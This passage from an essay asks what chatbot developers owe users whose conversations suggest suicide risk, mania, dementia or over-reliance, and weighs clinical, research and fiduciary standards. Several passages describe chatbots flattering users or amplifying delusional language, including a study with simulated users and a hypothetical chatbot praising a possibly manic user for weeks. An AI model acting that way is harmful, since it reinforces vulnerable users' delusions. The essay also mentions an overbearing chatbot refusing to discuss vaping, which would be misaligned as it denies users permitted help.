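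The Presidential Commission also made recommendations for companies that sell medical tests directly to consumers. Like chatbot developers, these companies handle health information without having patients. The Commission wanted them to tell customers before a purchase what they might find, what they would disclose and what they would withhold. It also wanted the industry to agree on when to refer people to a clinician. Chatbot developers could adopt both recommendations now. They have even more reason to tell people in advance what they might find and disclose, because chatbot users, unlike people who buy genetic tests, usually don't expect health information.

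### Four invented findings

Each case below involves an adult who uses a general-purpose chatbot, has accepted its terms of use and has not nominated a safety contact. Wolf and colleagues wrote their three categories (disclose, may disclose, do not disclose) for scans and genes, so applying them to conversations goes beyond what they proposed.

#### A plan for tonight

At 9 p.m. a woman writes that she has chosen a method and will kill herself when her roommate leaves for work at eleven.

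The company has little left to infer. She may be writing fiction or testing the chatbot, but the company can ask her, and taking her seriously in the meantime does little harm. Predicting whether she will act is much harder. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center. He estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. This is a good reason not to treat everyone at high risk as an emergency, but this woman's case is more urgent because she has named a time two hours away.

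A clinician could also do a lot in two hours. They would write a safety plan with her, help put the method out of reach and introduce her directly to someone who can take over, which clinicians call a warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a helpline number is not a safety plan. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals. Ajmani and colleagues define a responsible response as one that makes the user more ready to take a positive step while defusing the harmful one. Here the positive step might be telling the roommate before eleven. The company should at least not cut her off. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) proposes that signs of a crisis should override paywalls and usage limits, so that nobody loses the conversation by running out of free messages.

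Under Wolf's categories, researchers should disclose a life-threatening condition to the participant. That achieves nothing here, because the user reported it herself. US health privacy law also lets clinicians tell the roommate or the emergency services without her permission. The two sets of rules therefore differ on whether anyone else should know.

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company in early 2026 that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. Even if she has no trusted contact, the company can ask her whom to call tonight. If she refuses, sending help anyway is easier to justify than after an ambiguous flag. The Pennsylvania study of psychiatric hospitalization is not strong evidence against sending help, because it measured harm only among patients doctors disagreed about. However, she may stop writing if she expects the police. If she says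 that she has started and then goes silent, her position is much like that of the man with the apparent overdose in Kim and colleagues' example, and the company should call an ambulance if it can work out where she is.

#### Three weeks of messages at 4 a.m.

A man who usually sends a few messages a day starts sending hundreds, many of them before dawn. Over three weeks he writes that he barely needs sleep and has a business idea that will change the world. He then asks for help with a resignation letter.

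The company knows when he typed, but not whether he slept all afternoon, flew to another time zone or has a newborn baby. Comparing him with his own past is better than comparing him with other users, but mania is rare enough that a flag would probably still be wrong more often than right. If he is manic, though, a doctor might be able to treat him before he gives up his job. He accepted terms of use but never asked anyone to track his mood.

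Under Wolf's categories, the answer depends on how sure the company is. Researchers should disclose a confirmed finding of mania, because mania is grave and treatable. They should withhold a finding if nobody can establish its importance, and the company can't do that from the user's messages alone. A clinician who suspected mania would ask him about sleep, spending, drugs and earlier episodes without waiting for confirmation, and his answers would help confirm it or rule it out.

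The clinician's approach is better here, as long as the chatbot asks questions and does not diagnose him. It could point out that he has written at 4 a.m. on most nights this month, ask how he is sleeping, and suggest waiting two weeks before resigning. This is reasonable advice even for someone who is only excited, so a false alarm would do little harm. Telling him that software has classified him as possibly manic would give him a label that he can't check and that may well be wrong.

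#### Two years of simpler sentences

A retired teacher has used the chatbot daily for two years. Her sentences have become shorter, her vocabulary has narrowed, and she sometimes asks the same question several times in an afternoon.

These changes could be early signs of dementia, but she may instead have started dictating, bought a phone with a smaller keyboard or begun taking a drug that makes her drowsy, or her grandson may be using her account. Before treating the pattern as a sign of dementia, a company would have to follow consenting users for years and compare their writing with medical diagnoses. A sound finding could help her, because some causes of memory trouble are treatable and an early diagnosis of dementia would give her time to arrange her finances and care.

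Wolf and colleagues let researchers decide whether to disclose a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and the same rule would probably apply to a well-tested sign of dementia. The sign in her case is not well tested, so a researcher should say nothing. But her doctor would have to follow up the same changes, because patients rely on their doctors to notice them.

In this case the company should follow the researchers. Nothing is urgent, and many people would rather not learn from an app that they may have an incurable disease. The Presidential Commission says that even clinicians should respect a patient's wish not to know, as far as their other duties to the patient allow. Washington State's health data law is another reason not to look without her consent, since the company can answer her questions without guessing at her diagnosis. If developers ever validate such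 a test, they could offer it to people who want it. If she asks whether she has become more forgetful, the chatbot should tell her what she has been repeating and suggest that she see a doctor.

#### Five hours a day

A student's use of the chatbot grows from half an hour a week to five hours a day. He has stopped seeing his friends and writes that nobody else understands him.

The company can measure almost exactly how many hours he spends with the chatbot, but it can't easily tell whether the habit is harming him. The chatbot may be helping him through a bereavement, or it may be the reason he no longer sees anyone. Because the company controls the product, it can do something useful without settling this question or telling anyone. It can stop the chatbot from ending every reply with an invitation to continue, and have it encourage him to call a friend.

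Heavy reliance on a chatbot is not clearly a health condition, so a researcher applying Wolf's categories would probably not disclose it. A therapist could not ignore a patient's growing dependence on them, especially if the therapist charged by the hour. The AI company is closer to the therapist's position, since it may profit from the behavior it has detected. Showing the user how many hours they have spent with the chatbot would be a good start, because they can decide for themselves what the number means.

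### How a flag differs from a medical finding

#### The news is the monitoring

The woman with a suicide plan for tonight knows what she intends, but she may not know that software flagged her messages or that a stranger read them. For many suicide flags, then, it is more useful to tell the user what the company did than to tell her about her own health.

Health privacy law provides a partial model. As Cheon and colleagues note, patients can request an accounting of certain disclosures, including those a provider made to avert a serious threat. A chatbot company could offer users the same accounting and also list the times its own staff read their conversations, which the health rule does not cover. Patients have to know to ask for an accounting, so an automatic notice would be more useful.

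#### Telling someone who is deluded

Suppose a user has a delusion that a technology company is watching him. A message telling him that an employee has read his conversations would be true but could strengthen the delusion.

The company could reasonably delay the message, or ask a clinician to help word it. But it should not withhold the message from everyone its software classifies as deluded, because the software will often be wrong and the people with the best reason to dispute the flag would not know about it. A general explanation of the monitoring, shown to every user at sign-up and available later, does not single anyone out. If he asks the chatbot whether anyone can read his messages, the chatbot should not deny it, because discovering the lie later would give him much better grounds for his suspicions than the truth did.

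#### The chatbot may have made things worse

The researcher who scanned the medical student's brain had nothing to do with her tumor, but a chatbot developer can't always rule out that its product contributed to a user's mental state.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI can amplify delusional language. An AI model imitated the writing of 1,166 Reddit users who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling detached from reality, and of similar users who did not discuss mental health. Each simulated user had 34-turn conversations with three chatbots, and a classifier scored how closely the simulated user's language resembled delusion-related posts. The scores rose in the first group and stayed level or fell in the second. The rise was much smaller when the chatbot took the current score into account in its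 replies.

The study used one AI model talking to another, with no real person involved, so it can't show that chatbots cause psychosis. Some of the increase may come from the two models echoing each other. Several of the forums were about detachment or daydreaming, which are not delusions. The result about adjusted replies is still encouraging because it suggests that a company could use a noisy signal to make the chatbot more careful without labeling the user or telling anyone.

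If a chatbot has reinforced a user's delusion, its developer has a stronger duty to help than a passer-by would. The duty of easy rescue covers only help that requires little sacrifice from the rescuer. Someone who has contributed to the danger owes more, just as a driver who hits a cyclist has to stop even if other drivers are allowed to go past. Suppose the chatbot told the man who writes at 4 a.m. that his idea was brilliant, and kept doing so for three weeks. The company then has a duty to correct what the chatbot said as well as ask about his sleep. It can't know whether the praise made him ill, but it can check its records for exactly what the chatbot told him.

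The duty may extend to people the user harms. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who says a ChatGPT user harassed and threatened her while OpenAI failed to intervene. She claims the company owed reasonable care to her and other foreseeable victims. Her claim, like British Columbia's entrustment claim, is based on OpenAI having supplied the product.

#### A company can stop looking

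A doctor who never examines patients is negligent, but researchers have no general duty to search for findings. If the research rule applied to developers, a company could escape most of its duties by switching off its classifiers. Chatbot laws in some states prevent this for suicide risk, but a company could still stop looking for mania, delusions or excessive reliance. Wolf and colleagues object to researchers who make data anonymous only to avoid having to report findings. A rule against developers doing something similar would be hard to enforce if the company could plausibly say it was protecting its users' privacy.

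### Should developers be fiduciaries?

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgment and can't easily check it. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers are common examples. Kim and colleagues point out that the law has not traditionally treated researchers as fiduciaries. Treating developers as fiduciaries would therefore hold them to a higher standard than researchers.

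Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a company that designs a chatbot to act like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's duties. Under those duties, the chatbot would change its behavior when a user showed signs of distress, and it would not prolong conversations at the expense of the user's mental health. It would share private information without explicit permission only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a criminal investigation.

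*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) explains more fully where these duties come from. To be a fiduciary, a company must have undertaken to act for the user as well as having power over the user's interests. Employers have such power over their employees but are not fiduciaries. Lange argues that a company can give this undertaking through the design of its product, even if its terms of service deny it. Advertising can also suggest such an undertaking. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes the website of the companion app Replika, which describes its AI as "Always on your side". Lange thinks that the company behind a general assistant also becomes a fiduciary once someone has used the assistant for months and trusted it with personal details.

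Under this theory, a company's duty of care includes an "obligation to know". A company that fails to detect harm building up over weeks, when it could have, has failed in its duty even if it could not have prevented the harm. This would stop companies from avoiding responsibility by not looking. Lange limits the obligation to what is reasonable and wants independent reviewers to check any claim that monitoring would cost too much. Lange acknowledges that closer observation gives the company more power over its users. But the proposal is mainly for monitoring across groups of users, and a company could do much of this by studying overall patterns and improving the chatbot, without marking anyone's account as possibly manic.

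A duty of candor would require companies to tell users about important changes, including changes to when they intervene. OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals some months before it described the change to the Canadian government. A fiduciary would have told its users when it made the change.

The duty of loyalty matters most for the student who spends five hours a day with the chatbot. Lange would separate the staff responsible for increasing use from those who decide how the chatbot treats users. If a company can neither remove a conflict of interest nor keep it from influencing those decisions, it has to stop the activity that creates the conflict.

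#### Objections to the proposal

Critics of an earlier plan to make digital platforms fiduciaries argued that the platforms' business models conflict with loyalty to users, that nobody could enforce that loyalty at the platforms' scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duties to long relationships with AI assistants and presenting them as an addition to regulation. The limit only partly answers the objection about scale, because a popular assistant may have hundreds of millions of regular users.

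Erickson rejects the objection that a chatbot is a tool and, like a hammer, owes its user nothing. The duty would fall on the company, Erickson argues, and hammers don't offer advice on every part of a person's life. Another objection is that a chatbot with a duty to protect its users would become overbearing and refuse, for instance, to discuss vaping. Erickson would have the chatbot explain the risks of vaping and then answer the question.

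That works for vaping, but it is less clear what a user's best interests require in a mental health crisis. Doctors have training and professional standards to guide them, but a developer could sincerely believe it was serving a user by sending the police to her door. A company would also owe its fiduciary duties to the user, so those duties give it no reason to protect someone the user threatens. A doctor's duty to that person comes from *Tarasoff* and similar laws. The idea has limited legal force for now, and Lior, writing in Lawfare, notes that the related concept of "information fiduciaries" has not won wide acceptance.

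### The case for owing only honesty

At the other extreme, the maker of a general-purpose tool might owe users only the truth about its monitoring. People also write about suicide in notebooks and word processors, and nobody expects the manufacturers to respond. Adults who know a company scans their conversations can decide for themselves what to write.

Some researchers support parts of this view. Kwesi and colleagues propose stronger data protection and a gentle notice to users, but do not want to make developers fully responsible as mental health providers. The notice would appear when a conversation turns to serious distress, tell the user that the chatbot is not a licensed therapist, and link to confidential help. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that making companies liable for how they handle mental health could escalate users' distress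 and stop them from confiding. They describe chatbots as a kind of first aid for people who are struggling but not in crisis.

Their worry is plausible, because a company that fears lawsuits might answer every sad remark with a helpline number and end the conversation. But it is an objection to liability more than to duties, since a legislature could require a company to respond sensibly to a user in danger without making it pay damages whenever a user dies.

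Honesty alone is also not enough. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company's software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm. A notice saying that the software would flag such messages and that nobody would act on them would have been honest, but it would not have helped him. Unlike a notebook manufacturer, a company that monitors conversations may learn that someone is about to die.

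A more workable standard lies between a fiduciary's and a notebook maker's. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* recommends modeling chatbots on community helpers. (Several of the people who wrote it worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots, and two for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.) Saltz and Leibowicz describe a well-known method for such helpers called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). Volunteers learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them with it. They don't diagnose or treat anyone. A chatbot can already do most of this, and a company can make it do so well without presenting itself as a clinic.

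### Candidate duties, from strongest to weakest

This table lists the duties by how sure a company must be, from least to most, rather than by how much is at stake. Entries marked "Inference" extend the rules for clinicians and researchers to chatbots in ways that are not generally accepted.

| Duty | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish what the company monitors, who may read it and what a flag can lead to | Wide agreement |
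| 2. Respond to a user in crisis with suitable help, and keep the conversation open | Wide agreement on offering help; lifting paywalls and usage limits is a newer proposal |
| 3. Stop the chatbot from worsening a user's condition, and correct what it has told them | Wide agreement on avoiding harm; correcting past replies is an inference |
| 4. Decide how to respond before switching on a new classifier | Wide agreement for research, and a legal duty for suicide risk in some states; otherwise an inference |
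| 5. Test how often flags are right, and publish the results | Wide agreement on testing; publication is an inference |
| 6. Answer truthfully when users ask whether the company flagged them | Generally a legal right in the EU and Britain if the company still has the flag; elsewhere partly an inference |
| 7. Tell users afterward that staff read their conversation or that the company informed someone | A recommendation for police referrals; an inference for staff review |
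| 8. Look for harms the product may cause, such as delusions and excessive reliance, and raise them with the user | Part of the fiduciary proposal; an inference as a general duty |
| 9. Let users choose in advance who else should hear, and about what | An inference from consent in research |
| 10. Notify others without the user's consent in an emergency | Wide agreement that companies may; no agreement that they must |

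Publishing comes first because it doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy or on any theory of what a chatbot is. Someone who thinks developers owe users only honesty would accept it, and so would someone who thinks developers are fiduciaries. The Presidential Commission recommended the equivalent for clinicians, researchers and testing companies. Cheon and colleagues require advance notice for police referrals, and *Between Help and Harm* recommends that users be told when and how a crisis protocol starts. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature, recommends mandatory transparency so that outsiders can oversee the companies.

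A company owes a user a crisis response once it reasonably believes the user may be in danger, because the response does little harm if the belief is mistaken. For the same reason, it owes more careful replies to a user who seems deluded. Even a classifier that is often wrong can therefore trigger both duties.

Telling users about staff review is a lower priority than answering their questions because an unrequested message can reach someone at a bad time. But there is still reason to tell them even when the flag was wrong, as it was for the novelist. The company could wait a few days and then send a short notice that doesn't name a condition, unless telling the user would endanger someone or obstruct an investigation.

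The duty to look for other harms is narrower than a duty to screen users for illness because it covers only harms the chatbot may contribute to, such as delusions and excessive reliance. The chatbot plays no part in causing dementia, so a company that never analyzes the retired teacher's sentences has done nothing wrong.

Notifying others without consent requires the most certainty, because the company can't take the information back. The argument for a duty to notify is strongest when a human reviewer has read the conversation and it reveals an imminent threat to an identifiable person. Therapists in most states already have to act on such a threat. The argument is weaker for self-harm, because the user can usually say whom she wants the company to tell. A rule permitting disclosure in an emergency is therefore easier to defend than a general duty to report her. But if the company knows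 where she is and that she has stopped responding after a suicide attempt, it would have no good excuse for not calling an ambulance.
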